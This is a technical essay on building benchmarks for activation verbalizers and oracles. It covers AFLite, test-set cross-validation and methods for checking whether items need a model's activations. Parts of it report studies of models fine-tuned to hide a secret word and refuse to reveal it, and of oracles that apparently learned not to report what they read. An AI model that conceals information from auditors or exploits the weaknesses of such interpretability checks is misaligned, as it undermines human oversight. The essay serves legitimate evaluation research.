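The Dublin item survives the filter, but anyone who knows that Ireland uses the euro can still answer it from the text. A real model's embeddings contain much more knowledge than one feature, and a linear classifier may use some of it. An evaluator still needs a zero-shot solver to catch the items the classifier misses.

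### What the algorithm tries to minimize

Let $S$ be the set of remaining items, $\Phi(x_i)$ the embedding of item $i$ and $y_i$ its correct answer. Choose a held-out set $T$ at random and train a classifier $M_T$, from a family of classifiers $\mathcal{M}$, on the other items. Le Bras and colleagues call the expected accuracy on $T$ the representation bias of the dataset:

$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}\{M_T(\Phi(x_i)) = y_i\}\right].$$

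The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The ideal filter would find the subset of the original dataset $D$ with the lowest bias among all those with at least $n$ items:

$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \ge n} \mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}).$$

To link this goal to individual items, the researchers rewrote the expected accuracy as a sum over items. If every held-out set of a given size is equally likely, an item is held out with probability $|T|/|S|$. When it is held out, it contributes $1/|T|$ of the accuracy if the prediction is correct. Multiplying the two gives each item a weight of $1/|S|$, so

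$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s(i), \qquad s(i) = \Pr\left[M_T(\Phi(x_i)) = y_i \mid i \in T\right].$$

The predictability score estimates $s(i)$ from the *m* splits, so the representation bias is the average predictability score. (Le Bras and colleagues include the factor $1/|S|$ in the score itself.) In the euro example, the bias falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

Estimating the bias of one subset with the formula takes little computation, but there are far too many subsets to check. Even a set of 100 items has about $10^{29}$ subsets of 50. AFLite instead removes the items with the highest current scores. This would be the best choice if the other scores stayed the same, but every removal changes what later classifiers can learn, as Dublin's score shows.

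The threshold is another reason AFLite may not reach the minimum. In the euro example, the algorithm stops at four items because no score reaches the threshold of 0.75, although also removing Martinique would leave three items with a bias of zero. Stopping there is sensible when the evaluator would rather keep more items.

Le Bras and colleagues describe alternatives, such as removing one item at a time or removing items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen. A more careful algorithm could estimate how each removal would affect the other scores. They did not compare these options in experiments, so we don't know how far AFLite falls short of the optimum on real data.

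### The original experiments

The cleanest test used artificial data, so the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was. They placed points in concentric rings and trained classifiers to predict each point's ring. A linear classifier cannot separate the rings, but a support vector machine (SVM) that draws curved boundaries can. They then added features to every point that revealed the answer for 75% of the points and were random noise for the rest.

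On the dataset with the widest gap between rings, AFLite cut the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, roughly chance, while the SVM fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the narrowest gap, the SVM fell further, from 83.8% to 70.7%. The SVM had been using the shortcut too, so we would expect some decline.

The main test on real data used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). With RoBERTa embeddings, AFLite reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 pairs chosen at random, so the smaller training set accounts for only about four of the 30 points lost.

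Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the remaining pairs must be harder for people too. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

They also tested their own shortcut, in which a single model picked out the most predictable pairs in one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, almost ten points higher than on a dataset of the same size filtered with full AFLite. This supports repeating the process, but the one-pass version also lacked the many random splits, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from recomputing the scores.

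A separate run filtered less aggressively and kept 182,000 pairs. The researchers used it to test whether training on filtered data helps a model with sentence pairs from other sources, where SNLI's shortcuts should no longer work. They trained RoBERTa on the full data, on the filtered data and on a random subset the same size as the filtered data. The table gives accuracy in percent for the tests where they report results for all three training sets. HANS contains pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap or sentence structure, and the HANS scores cover only pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis.

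| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, hypothesis is a stretch of the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World and commonsense knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

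RoBERTa scored much higher on HANS when trained on AFLite's subset than on the random subset, although some of these scores varied widely between training runs. On noisy text the two subsets were within about a point of each other, and on world knowledge the random subset did better. The results suggest that RoBERTa had learned to rely on word overlap from many of the removed pairs. They are weaker evidence about whether the surviving pairs make a good test, because the experiment changed only the training data and tested the model on other data.

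For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those of questions whose answer was the second. They measured the difference between the two distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when distributions are identical. AFLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, while removing questions at random left it at 2.51. A large drop is unsurprising, since AFLite used these same embeddings to choose which questions to remove.

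An outside check found that some clues remained in WinoGrande. *Back to Square One* (2021) reports a baseline that was not given the two candidate answers and was scored as correct only if it got both questions in a pair right. It succeeded on 31% of the WinoGrande pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The same baseline reached 40% on the original Winograd questions, which experts wrote by hand.

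### Predictable from which part of the item?

AFLite usually computes embeddings from the full item. On SNLI, for instance, the classifier uses information from both the premise and the hypothesis. A high score therefore means the whole pair was easy to classify, but the pair may or may not be answerable from the hypothesis alone.

Many such items can survive the filter. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses without the premises, and it scored 72.0% on the original SNLI and 48.5% after filtering. Guessing among three equally common answers would give 33%, but the filtered data contains many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so a model could beat 33% just by favoring "neutral". The 48.5% therefore does not measure how many hypotheses still reveal their answers.

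The researchers also filtered two other datasets, MultiNLI and QNLI. On one of them (the paper's text and table disagree about which), RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.7% with the full input, but only from 63.9% to 59.4% with part of the input. The filter made the full task much harder but left most of the partial-input advantage in place.

AFLite can also make the opposite error and remove items that require both sentences. It removed an SNLI pair whose premise describes a little girl with a hat and whose hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat." The hypothesis alone does not settle whether the girl has a hat. The pair is easy, perhaps because the sentences share words, but it still tests whether a model compares them.

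This second error would be serious in a verbalization benchmark. For example, the target models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word may represent the word so clearly in their activations that a linear classifier can recover it, even though the input text gives no clue. If the filter's features included the activations, items about the secret word would get high predictability scores and AFLite would remove them, even though these are the items that an evaluator looking for privileged information wants to keep.

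The features must therefore come only from the input text $x$ and the question $q$, not from the target model's activations. In the formulas above, $\Phi(x_i)$ becomes $\Phi(x_i, q_i)$, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. A high score then means that a simple classifier trained on other items could predict the answer from the text.

The embeddings must come from a model without the target's fine-tuning. An embedding is a vector of activations, so if the model had that fine-tuning, the "text" features could contain the secret word. The answers must also vary across items. If every item asked about the same secret word, the classifiers would learn that word from their training items and the filter would flag the whole benchmark. Those flags would be correct, because a solver could get every item right by repeating one answer.

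Researchers in other fields have already restricted AFLite's input. In *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied models that decide which of two events in a text happened first. They say that their general-purpose methods for reducing bias, including AFLite, used a model that saw the events without the surrounding text. The benefit was small. On one dataset, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 31.8 to 32.7 on items where the usual order of events is misleading, but fell from 44.9 to 43.4 overall.

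Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, applied AFLite to embeddings of the answers alone in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs true answers with common misconceptions. Before filtering, a classifier using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, could tell true answers from false ones with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.715. After AFLite cut the dataset from 790 pairs to 476, the AUC was still 0.603. The researchers' own method, which removes pairs to weaken those six features, reached 0.528 at the same size. That comparison favors their method, but it also shows that clues can survive even when AFLite is applied to the part of the item that contains them.

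Even with restricted input, scale remains a problem. Each WinoGrande classifier trained on 10,000 questions, whereas the largest of the six tasks in Li and colleagues' comparison has 1,344 examples. Iterative Bias Pruning, a later method for filtering with text-only classifiers, trains them on the test set.

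## How can a filter be trained on the test set's text alone?

Many benchmarks consist only of a test set, so a text-only solver has no separate training data from which to learn their patterns. The evaluator can instead use cross-validation, which means dividing the test set into parts, training the solver on all but one of them, and scoring it on the part left out. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) uses this method to find questions in visual benchmarks that a model can answer without the image. In a verbalization benchmark, the evaluator would withhold the activations instead of the image.

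### What an untrained solver misses

An untrained solver does not learn which answers are common in a test set. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, takes a majority vote of three language models that see the answer options but not the question. Combining untrained solvers this way reduces the noise from any one model but cannot reveal which answers are common.

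Facts about the world contain more of these regularities than one might expect. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied LAMA, a benchmark of triples such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). They trained simple classifiers on other facts of the same kind, and these predicted some of the answers, even though learning where Dante was born should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Always giving the most common answer was right 17.3% of the time. A Naive Bayes classifier, which learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers, reached 24.6%. On manufacturers it reached 62.0%, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" contain the answer.

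A language model without extra training could also infer who makes the Chevrolet Impala, but not that Antarctica is the most common answer to LAMA's questions about continents. Two methods that tune prompts on similar facts seem to have learned this, because both predicted that Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in Antarctica.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed Qwen3-4B only the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark. The model picked the correct option 23% of the time without training and 41% after training on other questions. Sometimes the correct option was much longer than the rest, and in one chemistry question it was the only option without a unit.

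A filter based on untrained solvers can therefore make a test set look cleaner than it is. Chizhov and colleagues built GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, on which untrained models did worse when shown only the answer options. But a trained model picked the correct ending from the options alone 93% of the time on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

The same problem can affect a verbalization test. Li and colleagues invented 200 people with made-up attributes and trained a target model on their biographies. An untrained text-only solver should score about zero because it has never seen the made-up answers. But each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the most common value must apply to at least a tenth of the people. A solver that had seen other items could score around 10% by always giving that value. After Li and colleagues had taught the verbalizer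 similar biographies, LIT scored between 15% and 33% on these attributes, which is a smaller lead over 10% than over zero.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues call their procedure the Test-set Stress-Test, or TsT. They randomly divide the test set into equal parts called folds, usually five. They fine-tune Qwen2-7B on the questions, answer options and correct answers from four folds, then test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each fold held out in turn, so every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. When a benchmark had no training data, Chandak and colleagues trained on half of its test set and scored only the other half.

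Each question $x$ has a score $s(x)$. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct number. The benchmark's TsT score is the average of $s(x)$ over all questions.

A high $s(x)$ can have two causes. The model may have known the answer before the fine-tuning, or it may have learned a pattern from the other folds. To separate these, Brown and colleagues also score the same model without fine-tuning and take the difference:

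$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{ZS}(x), \qquad \Delta_{TsT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \Delta s(x).$$

Here $s_{ZS}(x)$ is the zero-shot score and $N$ is the number of questions.

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a question about the height of a refrigerator before training and 0.92 afterwards. On a question about the number of chairs in a room, it goes from 0.20 to 0.85 because it has learned that the answer is usually 2. Ranking by $s(x)$ puts the refrigerator question first, while ranking by $\Delta s(x)$ puts the chair question first. An evaluator who wants to find every question that can be answered without the image should use $s(x)$. $\Delta s(x)$ is more useful for deciding how to fix the benchmark, since a designer can add rooms with more varied numbers of chairs but cannot remove a model's existing knowledge of refrigerator heights.

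The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B without images or video. Brown and colleagues computed the differences before rounding.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Trained on other folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms filmed on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
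| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (questions from many academic fields) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. When CV-Bench asks which object is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is correct in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can easily learn these patterns from examples, though they are hard to guess without them.

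Training on the test set's text can reveal a difference between benchmarks that zero-shot testing misses. The zero-shot scores are 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two look about equally safe without training. Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

On MMMU, training barely changes Qwen2-7B's accuracy, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. GPT-4o is probably drawing on knowledge that Qwen2-7B lacks. MMMU covers many subjects and does not use templates, so training on questions about one subject helps a model little with another. Zero-shot scores without images also rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench, as we would expect if knowledge helps more on MMMU. An evaluator who looked only at $\Delta_{TsT}$ would wrongly conclude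 that MMMU's questions need their images.

The MMMU result also depends on the scoring rule. If the model gets credit only when its first choice is correct, training raises its score by 5.4 points instead of lowering it by 0.7. This can happen when a model picks the right option more often but with less confidence. Under either rule, a small difference shows only that this solver learned little, and a stronger one might learn more.

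Some of the gain from training can come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the score for a random guess. If they had counted them as wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and the extra five points would have reflected only the format of the answers. The gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns with different folds.

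### Iterative Bias Pruning and random removal

Iterative Bias Pruning (IBP) uses these scores in AFLite's loop. It repeats the cross-validation before each round of removals and stops when it has removed a chosen number of questions or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. The solver sees only the text, unlike AFLite's usual classifiers. The designer can rank questions by $s(x)$ or $\Delta s(x)$.

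A lower text-only score after pruning is weak evidence that the filter worked, because the filter removed questions for being predictable from text. Brown and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. This gap should widen if the filter has removed questions that did not need the video. They compare the result with removing the same number of questions at random, which should leave the gap roughly unchanged.

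On VSI-Bench, they measured the gap with LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions made from the same templates. Fine-tuning raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of what it learned may have been patterns in the text.

For IBP, they used a second kind of solver, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It trains in seconds on hand-picked features, such as the average size of an object in the training folds. They also wrote separate filters by hand, based on the answer statistics for each question type.

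| Method | Questions removed | Gap after removal | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| IBP, same share of every question type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| IBP, as many of each type as the hand-written filters | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |
| IBP, ranking multiple-choice and numerical questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

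The hand-written filters widened the gap the most. They also changed the mix of question types, but this does not explain their whole advantage, since the gap with IBP was only 14.7 when it removed the same number of each type. The rest must come from which questions they removed within each type. The hand-written filters lowered the model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the model had probably used the same shortcuts when it could see the video.

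The effect depends on the model used to measure it. Of seven models tested on the hand-filtered set, only three had a gap that grew by more than one point. The gap grew most for the two models that scored highest without video and so could lose the most points when shortcuts were removed.

Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU as a negative control. Since they had found few patterns there in training, removing the questions with the highest $\Delta s(x)$ should affect the gap no more than random removal. When they removed 100 of the 900 questions, the gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, went from 6.7 to 7.5. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so 7.5 is consistent with random removal.

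This control is weak, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap also hardly changed on the hand-filtered VSI-Bench, even though the other evidence suggests that the filters removed shortcuts there. Its gap might therefore have stayed about the same on MMMU even if filtering had improved that benchmark.

### Leaks between folds

Cross-validation assumes that the held-out questions are new to the solver, but two questions in different folds can be about the same video. For example, VSI-Bench asks in what order objects appear, and a solver trained on one such question about a video may infer part of the answer to another. To prevent this, an evaluator can use grouped folds, which keep all the questions about one scene in the same fold.

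Grouping the folds by scene lowered the random forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of the questions about order. It lowered Qwen2-7B's gain from training only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the model learned applied to new scenes. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results for both kinds of fold.

Hand-made features can leak the answer even when the folds are sound. One example is a feature that records how often an answer was correct in the training folds. An evaluator may compute it for every option, because this does not require knowing which option is correct, but computing it only for the correct answer to a held-out question would reveal that answer. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for such leaks by shuffling the correct answers in the held-out fold and computing the features again. Any feature of the held-out questions that changes depends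 on their answers and must be removed. They found several such features in their own lists and excluded them from the reported scores.

### Testing again after removal

Removing questions can also create new patterns. If a designer deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is 2, a solver can learn to avoid 2. IBP repeats the cross-validation after each round to detect new patterns. But Brown and colleagues did not repeat the test on the hand-filtered version of VSI-Bench, so we don't know how much a newly trained solver could still learn from it. They advise rerunning the test, with grouped folds, before releasing such a set.

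A falling average score during pruning is not enough to show that the remaining questions are free of patterns a solver could use. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the average $s(x)$ fell from 0.34 after IBP had removed 200 questions to 0.20 after it had removed 2,500, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Scores below chance suggest that pruning has kept questions whose answers go against the patterns in the rest of the set, and another solver could use that as a pattern too.

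Different solvers may also flag different questions. Qwen2-7B and the random forest each selected 200 questions to remove from VSI-Bench, but only about 19 were on both lists. Part of the difference may come from the scores, since Brown and colleagues ranked questions by $\Delta s(x)$ for Qwen2-7B and by $s(x)$ for the forest. But switching from Qwen2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B also changed which questions ranked in the top 1,000 by $\Delta s(x)$, replacing about 40% of them. An evaluator who wants labels that don't depend on one solver should run several and record which ones flagged each item.

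### Applying the test to verbalization

Brown and colleagues tested their method on images and videos. The procedure below is a proposal for applying it to verbalization benchmarks made of subject-relation-object triples, such as (United States, currency, dollar).

The solver should receive the question and the input text up to the last token whose activations the verbalizer receives. During training, it should also receive the correct answers from the other folds. It should not receive the activations, anything reconstructed from them, or the target model's output. The evaluator should also train a second solver on the questions alone. If both solvers answer an item correctly, the answer may be common for that relation. If only the solver with the text does, the text probably helped.

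The six tasks used by Li and colleagues contain 3,636 items, fewer than VSI-Bench. One solver could train on all six, but some patterns are specific to one relation. The task about national foods has only 36 items, so five folds would leave about 29 for training. An evaluator could learn very little from a small gain on that task, but might well find the pattern that Zhong and colleagues found in manufacturers' names by training a solver on the 864 questions about companies and their products.

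For open questions, the evaluator could list every answer that occurs in a task and compute the solver's probability for each. The score $s(x)$ would be the correct answer's share of the total. A verbose untrained solver can fail the 20-token rule, so training can raise the score just by teaching short answers. Scoring the untrained solver on the same list would reduce this effect. Long answers would need some adjustment, because models usually assign lower probabilities to longer strings.

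All items about the same subject should go in the same fold. Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five Wikipedia passages for each triple, so "United States" can appear in five items with the same question and answer. If an evaluator assigned these items to five folds at random, the chance that all five would land in the same fold is about $(1/5)^4$, or 0.16%. In the other 99.8% of cases, a solver tested on one of these items would have trained on at least one other passage about the United States with the answer "dollar", and could repeat that answer without having learned anything about currencies in general.

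The grouping should extend across relations. If an athlete appears in both the sports task and the position task, a solver that has learned he is a linebacker can infer that he plays American football. Passages that mention several subjects, such as "Percy Snow and Eric Snow", should also go in the same fold as all other items about those subjects. With these precautions, the solver can still learn that many European countries use the euro, which is the kind of pattern the test is meant to find.

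A comparison with and without activations can replace the gap between scores with and without video. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $h$ the activations, $S$ a text-only solver, $x$ the input text and $q$ the question, the activation gap is

$$G = \text{accuracy of } V(h, q) - \text{accuracy of } S(x, q).$$

The text-only solver must have the input text. Running the verbalizer with no activations would be closer to switching off the video, but the verbalizer gets the text only through the activations, so the gap would then include the benefit of information that an auditor can simply read. Unlike the video gap, the activation gap may well start at or below zero, as it did for LIT's averages on the six tasks.

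The solver in this formula should be different from the one used for filtering. Suppose a verbalizer and a text-only solver each get 60 of 100 items right, and their successes are unrelated. The evaluator removes 30 items that the solver got right. The solver now gets 30 of the remaining 70 right (43%), while the verbalizer should still get about 60%. The gap has grown from zero to 17 points, although the removal revealed nothing about the activations. Removing items at random, the usual control, would leave the gap near zero, so the filter would appear to have worked. Measuring the gap with a second solver avoids counting the removal of the first solver's lucky guesses as an improvement.

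With a separate solver, the evaluator can apply the random-removal control as Brown and colleagues did. Each random set should lose the same number of items from each relation as the filtered set, because a different mix of relations could change the gap. The evaluator should draw many such sets and check whether the filtered set's gap falls outside their range. The range will be very wide for a task as small as the one about foods, because removing half of its 36 items makes each remaining item worth more than five percentage points.

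Before trusting the filter on a new benchmark, an evaluator could try it on data with known patterns. In the first version of Li and colleagues' PersonaQA, invented people have attributes that fit their names, and an untrained text-only model correctly guessed their country of origin 36% of the time. Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people in a second version, and the same model scored 2%. A solver trained on items about other people should find a link between names and countries in the first version. In the second, if all the items about each person are in the same fold, it should learn only which answers are common. If it scores higher than it could by guessing common answers, the evaluator should look for a leak.

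## Does an item that survives filtering require the activations?

The filter keeps items that a text-only solver fails, but only some of these require the activations. For those items, the activations contain the answer and the text does not reveal it. A better text-only solver could answer others. No solver can reliably answer the rest, because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the activations lack the information.

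Some items may survive filtering only because the model used as the filter was too weak to answer them. Given only the text, Ministral must have solved at least 42 of the roughly 100 constellation questions that Llama3 missed. If an evaluator filtered this task with Llama3, another model of the same size could answer at least two fifths of the surviving questions from the text alone.

Unanswerable items are hard to notice because verbalizers often answer them anyway, and some of those answers will be right by luck. Bauer and colleagues think that the answers in LatentQA are often hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on it may reward guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracle frequently answers even when its confidence is low.

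Sampling several answers helps filter out lucky guesses. Bauer and colleagues tested an oracle that had to name a secret word from a single activation, and 46.6% of its answers were correct. They then drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct.

However, an oracle can also be consistently wrong. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), the source of the backtracking tests described earlier, also tested whether an oracle could predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target model wrote them. The oracle gave the numbers 10 and 12 for every problem, including ones whose answers were −8369 and 138. The target may not have computed the answers yet, or the oracle may have been unable to read them.

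### What a failed solver rules out

A dataset can contain a trivial shortcut that a text-only solver misses. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this with SNLI, a dataset of premise and hypothesis pairs that Le Bras and colleagues later filtered with AFLite. Researchers had been checking such datasets with partial-input baselines, models trained on only one of the two sentences, and took poor performance as a sign that the dataset was sound.

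Feng and colleagues made three copies of every pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label. A model given only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels, so it cannot beat chance. If it is also given the premise, it can get everything right by copying it.

A model that reads only the premise would expose this shortcut, so they built a second version in which neither sentence alone reveals the label. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), which together determine the label.

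| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If $a$ is the code word in the premise, $b$ the one in the hypothesis and $y$ the label, and the nine combinations are equally common, then

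$$P(y \mid a) = P(y \mid b) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad P(y \mid a, b) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Neither code word helps on its own, but a model that sees both never needs to understand the sentences.

Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. For example, it correctly classified "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction once it had the word "camera", probably because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. They describe the improvement as solving 15% of the "hard" examples, those the hypothesis-only model got wrong. This figure matches the net gain of 4.5 points divided by the original error of 29.9 points.

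This argument only partly applies to verbalization benchmarks. A solver that reads the question and the whole input text cannot miss a shortcut merely because the shortcut is split between two parts of the text. The full argument does apply to solvers that read less, such as one that reads only the question or only a few tokens before the word "Wait".

Any solver's failure rules out only the ways of answering that it could have found. Even a model that sees both code words needs other examples to learn that A and B together mean entailment, so an untrained model would fail on a dataset that a trained one could solve perfectly. Feng and colleagues compare these baselines to hypothesis tests. Each baseline checks for a particular kind of shortcut, and nobody can list all the kinds in advance.

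### A score of zero by selection

A solver's 0% score on the items that survive filtering is not evidence that they require the activations, because the filter removed every item the solver got right. Suppose a solver guesses at random on 1,000 items with four options each. It gets about 250 right, and the evaluator removes them. The solver's recorded score on the other 750 is 0%, but if it guessed again, it would get about 188 of them right, or 25%. Removing those 188 would leave 562 items, and a third run would again score about 25%.

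More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that the solver gets item $i$ right on a single try. The item survives with probability $1 - p_i$, so the solver's expected accuracy on a fresh run over the survivors is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)}{\sum_i (1 - p_i)}.$$

Under random guessing, every $p_i$ is 0.25, and so is the result. Stricter decision rules, such as requiring six correct answers out of ten, change which items survive, but the evaluator still cannot measure the items' difficulty from the runs used to select them.

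Rerunning the solver does not help if it always gives the same answer to the same item. Every $p_i$ is then either 0 or 1, and the fresh run also scores 0%, which shows only that the solver repeats its mistakes. The evaluator needs a held-out solver, one that played no part in choosing the items. It should be at least as capable as the original and preferably come from a different model family, because related models tend to fail on the same items.

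The evaluator has to compare the held-out solver's score with chance. Suppose the solver gets 40% of the 750 survivors right. If it can answer a share $g$ of them from the text and guesses among four options on the rest, then $g + (1 - g)/4 = 0.40$, which gives $g = 0.20$, or about 150 text-answerable survivors. The other 150 of its 300 correct answers were lucky guesses, and the evaluator cannot identify them from a single run. If the evaluator removes all 300 items, this solver becomes part of the filter, and the next check requires a different one.

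### Do the activations contain the answer?

A held-out solver can find surviving items that are answerable from the text, but it cannot distinguish items that require the activations from items that cannot be answered at all. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs evidence that the activations contain the answer.

One way to get it is to train a probe to predict the answer from the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, did this with copies of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and had to avoid saying it. They trained some copies to give hints and others to refuse any request for the secret. Linear probes identified the words almost perfectly, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the game.

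This does not show that the probes decoded the words themselves. As Bersia and Gaintseva point out, activations from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and test folds, so a probe could have learned to recognize each copy by some other trace of its fine-tuning and matched it to the right word. The problem resembles the SNLI version with the label in the premise, because the activations give away the answer through a shortcut that no text-only solver could detect. Testing the probes on copies excluded from training would be more convincing.

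They also used a method that requires no training on labeled examples. They averaged the activations of a fine-tuned copy and of the original model over the same kind of prompt, and took the difference:

$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original}}.$$

They passed δ through the model's output layer, which turns activations into scores for words, and checked how highly the secret word ranked. It ranked high when the copies were giving hints. When copies trained to refuse were refusing or answering unrelated requests, some rankings were close to those from a control with shuffled labels. An evaluator should be more cautious about such items, because δ may contain little for a reader to find.

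If a verbalizer fails on an item, the activations may still contain the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one oracle on the original model and others on the fine-tuned copies, then tested them all on the copies that gave hints. The table shows the results for copies fine-tuned only on the game.

| Oracle trained on | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
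| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle got worse at reading a word that was present throughout its training. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to output it, which suggests that these oracles had received the information and had learned not to report it. An evaluator who used such an oracle to decide which surviving items were unanswerable would throw out many good ones. Only part of the 94% is evidence of reading hidden information, because the average includes responses in which the copy hinted at its word, and a person could guess some words from the hints.

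Probes are still a useful benchmark for verbalizers. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never beat them by a significant margin. If a well-trained probe fails on an item, that is some reason to doubt that an oracle would do better. But the evaluator must test the probe on new examples. On a sycophancy task, Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.77 for a probe and 0.60 for an oracle, but they tested the probe on its training data and say its score is probably too high. A probe also needs many labeled examples of the same question, so it is of little use for open-ended questions such as why a model is about to change its approach.

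The target model's own behavior can provide evidence when a probe cannot. In the PersonaQA test with invented people, for example, an evaluator could ask the target model about each person and keep only the items it answers correctly. If the model cannot name a person's country when asked directly, its activations probably don't contain that information for the verbalizer to read.

The target's behavior can also serve as the answer key. Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of evaluations for activation oracles. In one evaluation, the oracle predicts which option the target would choose on an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning and forced it to answer. Errors in the exam's answer key don't affect the scoring, because the correct prediction is whatever the target would answer. A text-only solver that knows the subject would still predict a capable target's answers well,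 so the most informative items are those the target would get wrong.

Behavioral evidence has two weaknesses. A correct answer shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but the model may retrieve it at a later layer or token than the one the verbalizer reads. A model that does not give the answer may still represent it. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle recovered secret words from some of the model copies trained to refuse, although less reliably than from those trained to give hints.

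### Same tokens, different internal states

Another way to check whether a verbalizer uses its activations is to replace them with activations from another text and keep the question the same. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape et al., 2023) used this kind of swap on models that read paired inputs. For example, it replaced the premise of a sentence pair with a random one, which should change a prediction of "entailment" or "contradiction" to "neutral".

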